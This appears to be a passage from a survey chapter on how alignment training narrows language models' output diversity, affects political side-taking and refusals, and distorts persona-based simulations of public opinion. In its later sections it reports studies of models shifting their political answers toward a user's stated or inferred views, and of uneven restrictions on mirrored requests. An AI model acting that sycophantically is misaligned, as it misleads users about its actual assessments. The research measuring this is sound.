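Both accounts concern preference optimisation, but models can lose much of their variety before it begins. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts how SFT and reinforcement learning affect variety. SFT penalises a model for giving low probability to any of the training answers, which pushes it to cover them all. Reinforcement learning with a penalty evaluates only the answers the model produces, so the model can settle on one good kind of answer and drop the rest with little penalty. SFT should therefore preserve variety if the training answers are varied, but often they aren't. If every question has only one training answer, the model minimises its loss by always giving that answer.

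Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety across the public checkpoints of Olmo 3, at 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The checkpoints come from three training routes that start from the same base model. The Think models are trained on long worked solutions, the Instruct models are trained on a broader mix of direct answers, and the RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes in percentage points of the base model's variety.

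| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety in SFT, where all 2.3 million examples came from two other models. The Instruct models started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, and their own SFT, which used examples from several sources, restored some of that variety. DPO then removed more variety from the Instruct models than from the Think models, but the Instruct models had more left at that point. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data matters more than which method is used, although the study compared training routes that differ in several ways and did not vary the data alone.

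Losing variety can be desirable, since a base model's 16 answers to a sum differ partly because many are wrong. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of small programming tasks, but 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions. Opinion questions have no wrong answers to weed out, and the loss there was among the steepest. On PRISM, a set of prompts used to test whether models offer more than one perspective on contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of its variety. Its answers had become alike in wording and theme, but a classifier found that they contradicted one another more often than not. The researchers couldn't tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of positions or just inconsistency. The Instruct model's answers contradicted one another less, which suggests its positions had converged too.

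The formula also predicts the small loss on the RL-Zero route. Every correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one earns 0, so the optimum drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why training can fall short of this optimum in practice. A real model usually cannot represent it exactly, and with a small β, training then favours whichever reachable distribution has more correct answers, however narrow it is. On school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning did reduce the Instruct model's variety, by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

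If SFT narrows a model's answers because its examples are narrow, training on varied examples should make the answers more varied again. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this on four small aligned models. They divided the chance that two independent answers from a model to the same question match by the chance that two people's answers match. In the running example, two answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 before training and about 0.98 after it, a ratio of 1.9. Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on American and international surveys. After enough further SFT on real respondents' answers, all four came close to 1. They also prove that the difference between the two chances can never exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution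 to the model's, and SFT reduces this divergence.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, went further by training models to match the whole distribution of a group's answers. On OpinionQA questions that were not in the training data, the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and those of 22 groups fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 with the largest fine-tuned model. A uniform guess scores 0.178, and a fresh sample of people from the same groups scores 0.031. Neither study supports the idea that fine-tuning inherently destroys variety, though ordinary assistant training does not target it.

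### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model that always gives the same answer may have lost the information about how people disagree, or it may still have that information and not use it when answering. Jang and colleagues separated these possibilities with tasks where the correct distribution of answers is known. When they told GPT-4o to say A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it said A in all 200 trials. When they swapped the percentages, it said B every time, so the instruction did affect its answer, but it always gave the more likely letter instead of varying its answers. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of its replies.

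Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before each token is drawn, could not fix this. In the 70–30 task, the odds in favour of A were over two million to one. Bringing them down to 70–30 would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

To find out where the failure arises, Jang and colleagues gave five such tasks to base and aligned models and measured the total variation distance between the requested distribution and the answers. The distance was larger for the aligned model in all three families they compared: 0.34 against 0.19 for Llama 3.1, 0.45 against 0.20 for Mistral, and 0.54 against 0.20 for Qwen2.5. Public descriptions of the Mistral model mention SFT but no RLHF, which again suggests that the failure does not require preference optimisation. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage, the distance grew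 with each stage.

| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

To test whether any further training would have the same harmful effect, the researchers included Qwen2.5-Coder, which was made by pretraining the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens, largely code, without instruction tuning. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version of the same base model reached 0.540.

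Base models had received three worked examples in the prompt and aligned models none, which could have exaggerated the gap. A further experiment kept the prompt fixed and changed only the weights. It took the difference between the base and aligned weights and added it to the base model in steps of a quarter. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.198 to 0.459 when the whole difference was added, and to 0.519 at 125% of the difference. The prompt therefore explains some, but not most, of the original gap. The OLMo-2 figures can't show how much each stage would contribute on its own, because every stage starts from the previous one's result.

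The same models could describe the distributions that they failed to sample from. When GPT-4o was asked to write out the probabilities, or to list twenty answers in the right proportions, its average distance over the five tasks was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time. Sampling requires giving different answers on different occasions, so a model that always gives its most probable reply must fail. It can still describe the distribution, because a description such as "70% A, 30% B" can be the most probable reply. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the same explanation and bases a method on it. Asking for five jokes with their probabilities, instead of one joke, restored about two-thirds of the base model's variety in creative writing.

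Jang and colleagues then turned to real opinions, using 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point scales. They had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different personas and pooled the answers. They also had it estimate, in a single reply, what share of the public would choose each option. The pooled answers differed from Pew's results by a distance of 0.46, meaning that 46 of every 100 answers would have to change to match the public. The single-reply estimates were closer, at 0.22. Choosing personas to match each survey's respondents didn't help (0.48). Varying the phrasing and the order of the options between calls reduced the distance to 0.36, still much larger than the estimates' 0.22.

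Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o described public opinion least accurately, its descriptions were closer to the survey results than its direct answers were (a distance of 0.34 against 0.49). Pew publishes its results, so some of this accuracy may come from recalling them, and descriptions of a population nobody has surveyed could be much less reliable. Still, much of the knowledge of public disagreement that seems lost remains in the model. Alignment training changes the model's answers to direct questions far more than it changes what the model can report about other people's answers.

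### Losing variety without changing sides

A lower survey score can't show whether a model's answers have become less varied or changed sides. Under the formula for the optimum, either can happen without the other. In the table, "side" means the position the model takes more often.

| Support in the reference model | Raters who prefer support | β | Support after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
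| 60% | 60% | 0.1 | 99% | Same side, variety gone |
| 30% | 84% | 1 | 69% | Other side, variety kept |
| 40% | 60% | 0.1 | 97% | Other side, variety gone |

Typicality bias alone can only produce the result in the top row, because raising probabilities to a power never changes which answer is most likely. A model switches sides only if something favours the other position, such as raters' preferences or the content of the example answers. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, models came to favour the rewarded value by default even where they had previously leaned the other way, which is the combination in the bottom row.

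An average score alone doesn't show whether the model's most common answer changed or its answers became less varied. In the top row, the base model already favoured the policy, but average support still rises by 39 points after alignment. If a researcher reported only the average, this would look like a large political shift. A study therefore has to report the most common answer and the spread of answers separately, for both the base model and the aligned one.

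In free text, unlike in the two-answer example, a model can also converge on an answer that contains both positions. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports this for Llama 2 on yes-or-no questions on which sources disagree. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat version mostly gave both sides. The chat version's five answers to a question were more alike, but a person who read just one of them would see more points of view than in one of the base model's answers.

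## When does an aligned model decline to take a side?

A model can avoid taking a side in several ways. Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal. The model refuses if it won't discuss the question, hedges if it answers with so many qualifications that its position is hard to make out, and lists both sides if it sets out each camp's arguments and endorses neither. Even-handedness is different because it means giving people on opposite sides equally good help, which takes at least two answers to show. An even-handed model could write a forceful essay for legal abortion for one user and an equally forceful essay against it for another, though neither essay would be neutral.

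Studies define refusal differently. Some count only a failure to engage with the question, while others also count answers that list both sides. This is one reason published refusal rates on political questions range from near zero to 100%.

### One question in several formats

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that whether a model takes a side depends heavily on the format of the question. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on a left–right economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian social scale. One of its 62 propositions is "The rich are too highly taxed". The answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with no neutral option, so a model that lists arguments on both sides gets no score. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 had told the models to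 pick an option.

Röttger and colleagues put the propositions to ten aligned models without telling them to choose an option. OpenAI's four models chose an option once in 248 attempts. Even the most willing model, from the French company Mistral, did so only 76% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the answers in which a model had not chosen. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. It argued for both sides in 63, argued for one side anyway in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. So the same model may look balanced on the tax question when it answers freely, but left-wing or right-wing when told to choose.

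The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to take a clear stance on each proposition in a piece of writing, such as a blog post. The majority answer changed from agreement in the multiple-choice format to disagreement in the writing tasks on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never the other way. On one proposition, the Mistral model agreed under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice question and disagreed in all ten writing tasks. Most of the changes were towards the economic right and towards libertarian positions. But because every change went from agreement to disagreement, a simpler explanation than ideology may be that the models agree more readily with a statement when it comes with a list of options. In that case, the political direction of the changes depends on how the propositions are worded.

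When the researchers reworded the multiple-choice prompt, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but how far left they appeared varied a lot. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, moved it by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart.

Question format still affects the answers newer models give. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites two recent results. Sakhawat and colleagues found 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. Barmettler found that most models gave left-leaning answers to questionnaires but took moderate positions when voting on 48 actual Swiss referenda. Referenda also force a choice, so forced choice can't explain that difference. Perhaps models lean further left on abstract principles than on specific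 laws.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) measures avoidance separately from ideological lean. It first estimates how likely a model is to avoid a question, then estimates its lean from the remaining answers. Off-the-shelf models often avoided responding to the study's ideological statements, and the researchers think this calls earlier claims of partisan bias into question. The avoidance does weaken claims that rest on forced answers, but it doesn't show that a model is balanced when it does answer.

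### From partisan completions to balanced summaries

These studies tested only aligned models. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, before and after alignment training. Both versions received the same 84 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences. Some were about contested policies ("Abortion access in America should be..."), and others about history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak.

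The base model often wrote in whatever voice the prompt suggested. It called abortion access a right, predicted that Medicare for All would be a disaster, and used "we" when continuing a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The aligned version called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and began to list arguments for and against it. It described the ACLU as an outsider would. Both versions gave similar advice about steak.

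Tam also looked for a partisan signal inside the model. Each of the model's layers represents text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam fed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to the aligned version and took the numbers from layer 18 of 32. A statistical procedure then gave each number a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum best separates Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. This scoring tool, called a probe, gives positive scores to text that resembles Republican tweets and negative scores to text that resembles Democratic ones. Given one tweet from each party, it scores the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time. The table shows its scores for the 84 prompts.

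| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |

After alignment training, the scores were spread less than a third as widely. The base model's highest score came from a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and that prompt alone accounts for more than a quarter of the base model's variance. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, so the narrowing doesn't depend on one unusual prompt.

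The narrowing is harder to interpret because Tam fitted the probe only on the aligned version. The weights that separate the parties in that version may pick up something else in the base model. Tam therefore warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan, although its completions did seem to follow them. The aligned version's scores also need careful interpretation, because almost all are on the Republican side of zero, yet its text was not right-leaning. The evidence also comes from a single small model. Meta trained it with several rounds of SFT and DPO, so the comparison can't show which method produced the balanced summaries. However, Bhatia and colleagues found with WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, that models can learn neutral answers from SFT examples alone.

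The probe's accuracy in separating the parties is stronger evidence that the aligned model still represents the difference between them. Alignment training changed what the model writes without removing what it had learned about partisanship. Similarly, GPT-4o can describe public disagreements that its own answers don't reproduce.

Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may result from their formats, since a model that must agree or disagree cannot answer that there are arguments on both sides. That may well be true of Llama 3.1 8B, but it can't fully explain the lean in newer models, because some take a side even when the format doesn't require it. In conversations where the user had revealed no political views, Timoneda asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 whether abortion should be legal. The model took a position in 98% of its answers, and its first answers averaged 6.79 on a scale from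 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

### What developers aim for

Developers say they want neutral answers, and they have commercial reasons to want them. Fortune (2025) describes how the Trump administration's procurement rules and public complaints have made bias a business risk for AI companies.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. To test this, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One version of the immigration question asks what role the border plays in security and the economy, and another says that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 then graded each answer for five faults:

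- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user has not asked for that
- refusing without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, while the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often the political ones are biased. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, repeats the aim and refers to this test but gives no new scores.

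Anthropic puts more weight on equal treatment. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal from its answers. Claude should offer no unsolicited political opinions, but it should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Anthropic tests for equal treatment with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposite sides. A Claude model checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

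Claude was tested with its usual system prompt, the standing instructions a model sees before a conversation, which included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the result. The choice of grader seems to matter less, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of the pairs. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

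Meta presented fewer refusals as an improvement. It said that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4, as quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). According to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, Meta also said that Llama 4 refused one side more than the other on less than 1% of prompts and showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. In Anthropic's test, however, Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, more than any other model tested. The two companies used different prompts, so both figures may be right. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI questioned the goal of reducing refusals, telling Axios that they are an important part of making a model usable for many people.

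### Mirrored requests

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison by pairing subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism, and asking models to argue for and against each. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

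A judge model gave two scores. Sentiment consistency measures how similar the rhetoric is in the two answers, for example whether only one of them contains caveats. Helpfulness consistency measures how directly the answers do what the user asked. It is included because a model could score well on sentiment consistency by hedging everything. A model that adopts the slant of each request does well on helpfulness and badly on sentiment. Leading models scored between 25% and 47% on sentiment consistency and between 64% and 88% on helpfulness consistency. GPT-5.5 scored 38% and 76%.

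These scores are far below those in Anthropic's test, partly because Anthropic compares opposing requests on one topic, whereas Phan and colleagues compare requests about different subjects. Reagan and Obama did different things in office, so two honest essays about them need not have the same tone. The helpfulness score is also a weak measure of consistency because it is an average over single answers. A model that helped one side fully and the other only partly could score the same as one that treated both sides alike. Differences between the subjects still don't easily explain the example of the two religions, since GPT-5.5 applied a restriction to one request but not the other.

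### Who gets an answer

The developers' tests vary the slant of the request but give the model no other information about the user. Timoneda varied the user's stated view in 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. In each one, a simulated user chatted about a topic, revealed a randomly assigned view of it, asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a clear reply. Two judge models scored the answers. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal whenever the model gives no view of its own, even if it explains both sides at length. The table shows how often the models refused on abortion and on a trivial question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

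| Model | No view given: abortion | No view given: pizza |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 58% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | 27% |

All six models gave views on pizza more often than on abortion, and all shifted towards the user's taste. Their reluctance to give views on abortion is therefore specific to that topic. On climate change, where there is a scientific consensus, five of the six almost always took a position. Gemma, the exception, avoided a position in almost half of its answers to sceptics. Grok answered sceptics but often played down the severity of climate change, and in about a quarter of these answers it took the sceptic's side outright. Every model condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it.

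On abortion, the user's politics affected both whether the models answered and what they said. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone, but on a scale with a midpoint of 5, its average score was 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. Grok 4.3 gave restrictive answers to conservatives and moderate ones to liberals, though an earlier release behaved differently. If a researcher scored every refusal as 5, most of these models would look centrist.

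Some models had also conveyed a position before the direct question. DeepSeek and Mistral gave no view in about three-quarters of their answers to that question, but both had replied with increasing sympathy as the user described the user's own views. By the last of these earlier replies, DeepSeek averaged 2.9 with strongly conservative users and 6.9 with strongly liberal ones.

The result for GPT-5.5 is robust because the model answered so often. The shifts for Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral rest on few answers, and under Timoneda's worst-case calculations they could disappear if the models had answered everyone. Timoneda reached the three commercial models through the developer interface. Anthropic states its aims for its own platforms, where a system prompt reinforces them, so Claude may behave differently in the app.

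Questionnaire answers also depend on the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put the 500 most partisan of their Pew questions to six leading models. When the prompt gave no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. This share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when the user was a progressive Democrat. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

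Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the usual left lean may be partly an adaptation to a presumed liberal questioner, which would help explain this imbalance. When they asked the models what answer the unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, and most described the questioner as a researcher, pollster or academic. The researchers note that a model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its answer. Some imbalance would also occur anyway, because models that start on the left have less room to move further left. The imbalance doesn't seem to carry over to free text. OpenAI found that charged liberal questions affected answers more than charged conservative ones, and most of Timoneda's models sided more readily with users who described liberal views than with those who described conservative ones.

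Whether a model takes a side can also depend on which country a question is about and the language it is asked in. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that widely used models from five companies were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Urman and Makhortykh, whom Timoneda cites, found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

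### Is neutrality itself a position?

Developers treat neutrality as a goal they can approach, and evidence suggests that training and prompting help. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about a thousand prompts, rewarding answers that were both balanced and useful. Its sentiment consistency rose from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness consistency from 52% to 95%. Both scores were higher than those of any leading model they tested. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the result.

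Critics argue that nobody can write rules for neutral answers without making political judgments. Timoneda points out that a developer has to decide which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and whose views deserve consideration. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone has to judge where consensus exists. Tam adds that even a balanced summary has to put one argument first and leave others out.

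Timoneda scored positions on Catalan independence on a ten-point scale, with 4 to 6 as the neutral range. Timoneda scored saying that Spain and Catalonia should resolve the matter within the constitutional framework as leaning towards the union, although it might sound like a way of staying out of the dispute.

People who disagree about whether a model can be neutral are partly talking about different things. The evidence that neutrality is attainable concerns equal treatment of both sides in a dispute that someone has already defined, which developers can measure and improve. The objection concerns which disputes to test and what counts as the middle, and no score on such a test can justify those choices. Anthropic concedes part of this when it writes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and its own test covers mainly American politics. A model that passes that test treats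 both sides of American debates alike but may still take a side in another country's politics.

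## Can an aligned model still speak for different kinds of people?

A model that avoids giving its own view on abortion may still take a position if the user tells it to answer as a 45-year-old Republican would. Researchers call this persona prompting. They use it to test questionnaires before paying for a real survey and to create the people in simulated societies.

A researcher can use persona prompting to collect many separate answers, as if from many Republicans, that add up to the group's opinions. The researcher can also use it to get an estimate, in a single reply, of the share of Republicans who would choose each option. Grief-Albert and colleagues call the first task emulation and the second estimation. They argue that studies disagree about how well language models simulate the public largely because researchers have treated the two tasks as one.

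### Simulated respondents and direct estimates

The comparison of the two tasks used the base and aligned versions of three models and 59 questions about the economy, each with four options, from a September 2019 Pew survey. The models answered first with no group named, and then as Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people. For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers to each question, and another model sorted them into the survey's options. For estimation, each model wrote a percentage for each option. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, where lower is better and a uniform guess scores 0.582.

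| Model | Emulation: base | Emulation: aligned | Estimation: base | Estimation: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

For every model and every group, the base version emulated the group better than the aligned version did, even though the researchers had raised the aligned models' temperature to 1.5 to make their answers more varied. Two of the three aligned models did worse than a uniform guess. By a measure of shared word pairs, an aligned model's answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as its base version's. The base models did less well by total variation distance, which gives no credit for near misses, beating a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

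The aligned versions of two models estimated answers better than their base versions did, and the third model's two versions were level. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, did best at 0.267. The aligned Olmo 32B model's estimates were also closer to the real answers than any of the emulated results. An aligned model is therefore the better choice for someone who only needs percentages. The base models' advantage matters when a researcher needs the respondents' own words.

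Base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their size among people, while aligned models roughly doubled them. The base models generally reproduced more accurately which groups think alike. In the 32B pair, though, the two versions did this almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.59, so alignment had mostly changed the size of the differences.

A loss of variety within each group can produce this kind of exaggeration by itself. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, a gap of 20 points. If training squares the odds of each group's more common answer, the model's figures become 69% and 31%. The gap grows to 38 points, although each party still leans the same way. The effect can reverse when both parties lean the same way. Support of 90% and 80%, for example, becomes 99% and 94%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to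 about 5.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared, question by question, the answers models give for a country with their estimates of how its people answer. They had three aligned open models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. In a separate prompt, they asked the models what percentage of people in that country would choose each option. The estimated percentages had alignment scores between 0.84 and 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the letter probabilities. Almost all of this advantage came from how the percentages were spread across the options, because the top option was about as close to the public's top option with both methods. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest estimated percentage was not the one the model chose when answering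 for that country. A good score for estimates can therefore be based on answers that a user would rarely see.

Estimates can also score well by accident. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to Olmo 3.1 32B's estimates among 66 countries and regions, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Both the model's estimates and Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly over the options.

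As a remedy, Liu, Kaneko and Chu take a weighted average of the two distributions, choosing the weight so that the top option is usually the model's own answer. This describes the model better. Over six models and three sets of questions, the average shared the model's top answer 95.6% of the time, against 71.6% for the estimates alone. But it predicts public opinion slightly worse, as its total variation distance from the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. Mongolia fell from second place to tenth.

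### How easily aligned models take on a persona

In the 2023 OpinionQA tests, the base model davinci matched the opinions of every group it was asked to speak for more closely than text-davinci-003 did. By a different measure, more alignment training makes models easier to steer. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested models with personas that combined a group with an opinion, such as a political liberal who favours a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Each model wrote 50 statements per persona, and GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each statement supported. Among models built on Llama 2, those with only SFT supported the requested side 81.1% of the time, compared with 87.8% for DPO models and 90.3% for RLHF models. Meta trained the RLHF models on different data from the others, so the training method may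 not explain all of the difference. The study included no base models.

Steering succeeded 9.7% less often when the opinion was unusual for the group, as with a liberal who wants more military spending. Models sometimes generated arguments for the group's typical view despite being instructed otherwise. In Pew's data, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly linked to the other side.

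The models that followed instructions best also wrote the least varied statements. GPT-3.5 was the easiest to steer, and its statements for the same persona differed in meaning by an average of 0.186, compared with 0.415 for Llama 2's 70B chat model and 0.535 for the 70B model with only SFT. A model can therefore argue reliably for the requested side and still make all of that side's supporters sound alike.

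Newer commercial models also shift a long way when given a persona. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 70-item political questionnaire. The models answered it with no persona and with 12 personas, from moderate to extreme, ten times each. The persona accounted for about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while differences between the models accounted for less than 3%. The persona's share is high partly because the personas were chosen to span the political spectrum. The small differences between models are more informative, because a model that resisted the personas would have stood out.

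The models chose the neutral option 38% of the time without a persona and 2% of the time when given the persona of a revolutionary economic leftist. But the questionnaire required a single label for each item, which may have made the models look more steerable than they would be in conversation.

The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points from their starting positions, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 38 points. Most of the models had started on the left, so they had further to move right. They ended closer to the left-wing target (8 points away) than to the right-wing one (11 points). On the economic scale, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers when playing the most radical leftist than when playing the next most radical one.

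The models also tended to bundle economic and social opinions. Giving a model a persona defined only by economic views also shifted its answers on social issues, towards the usual left-progressive or right-traditional combination. In smaller tests, this happened even when the prompt asked for an unusual combination, such as left-wing economics with traditional social values. Bućan and colleagues did not compare the answers with those of real people, so their results show how far personas shift a model's answers, but not whether those answers match the views of the group.

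### Shifting with the persona and still caricaturing the group

A caricature exaggerates what sets a group apart and leaves out how much its members differ. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) examined whether current aligned models caricature people in this way in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave each model a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then asked it that person's survey questions. They tested Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 on three American surveys and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on one. The table compares the simulated publics with the real ones, and a value of 1 would be a perfect match.

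| Ratio to the human value | Qwen3.8 | Gemma 4 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

The models responded to the persona, but mostly to its party. If a simulated person opposed climate regulation, their view on veterans' health care was far easier to guess than a real person's would be. Political scientists have found since the 1960s that only the most politically engaged citizens hold views this consistent. GPT-6.1-Sol had the most extreme result on every measure, but it answered all of a person's questions in one reply, which may have encouraged consistency.

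More randomness makes the correlations look better, but it also makes each simulated person less consistent. When Bang and colleagues raised the temperature, asked for diversity or added life stories, unrelated issues became less correlated because each simulated person answered less predictably. Real respondents mostly give the same answers when asked again ten days later. With these changes, Qwen3.8's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real respondents. The researchers instead gave each simulated person a fixed level of interest in politics, a set of values and some departures from the party line. At equal consistency, this method reproduced the human correlations better than any alternative they tried on the two open models, but not as well as a second sample of people would.

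*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the version of a model that reacts more to personas also predicts groups' answers better. It used OpinionQA to make eight comparisons between versions of open models. In all eight, the version that reacted more had gone through alignment training, and in six it predicted the groups' answers less well than the other version. How readily a model reacts to a persona is therefore a poor guide to how well it represents the group. The largest loss, for Qwen2.5, was 1.41 nats, which means that the more reactive version gave people's actual answers about a quarter of the probability that the other version did.

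Neither study can show that alignment training creates the whole caricature. Bang and colleagues tested no base models, and a profile with a party and an age gives a model little information about how one Democrat differs from another. The matched pairs of Grief-Albert and colleagues provide stronger evidence that alignment exaggerates differences between groups.

### Can training remove a point of view?

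Dierking and colleagues found a more serious failure in their experiments on cultural values, in which training always rewarded the same side. They then told the trained models which principle to follow, such as putting individual autonomy first. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching action under each of two opposite instructions.

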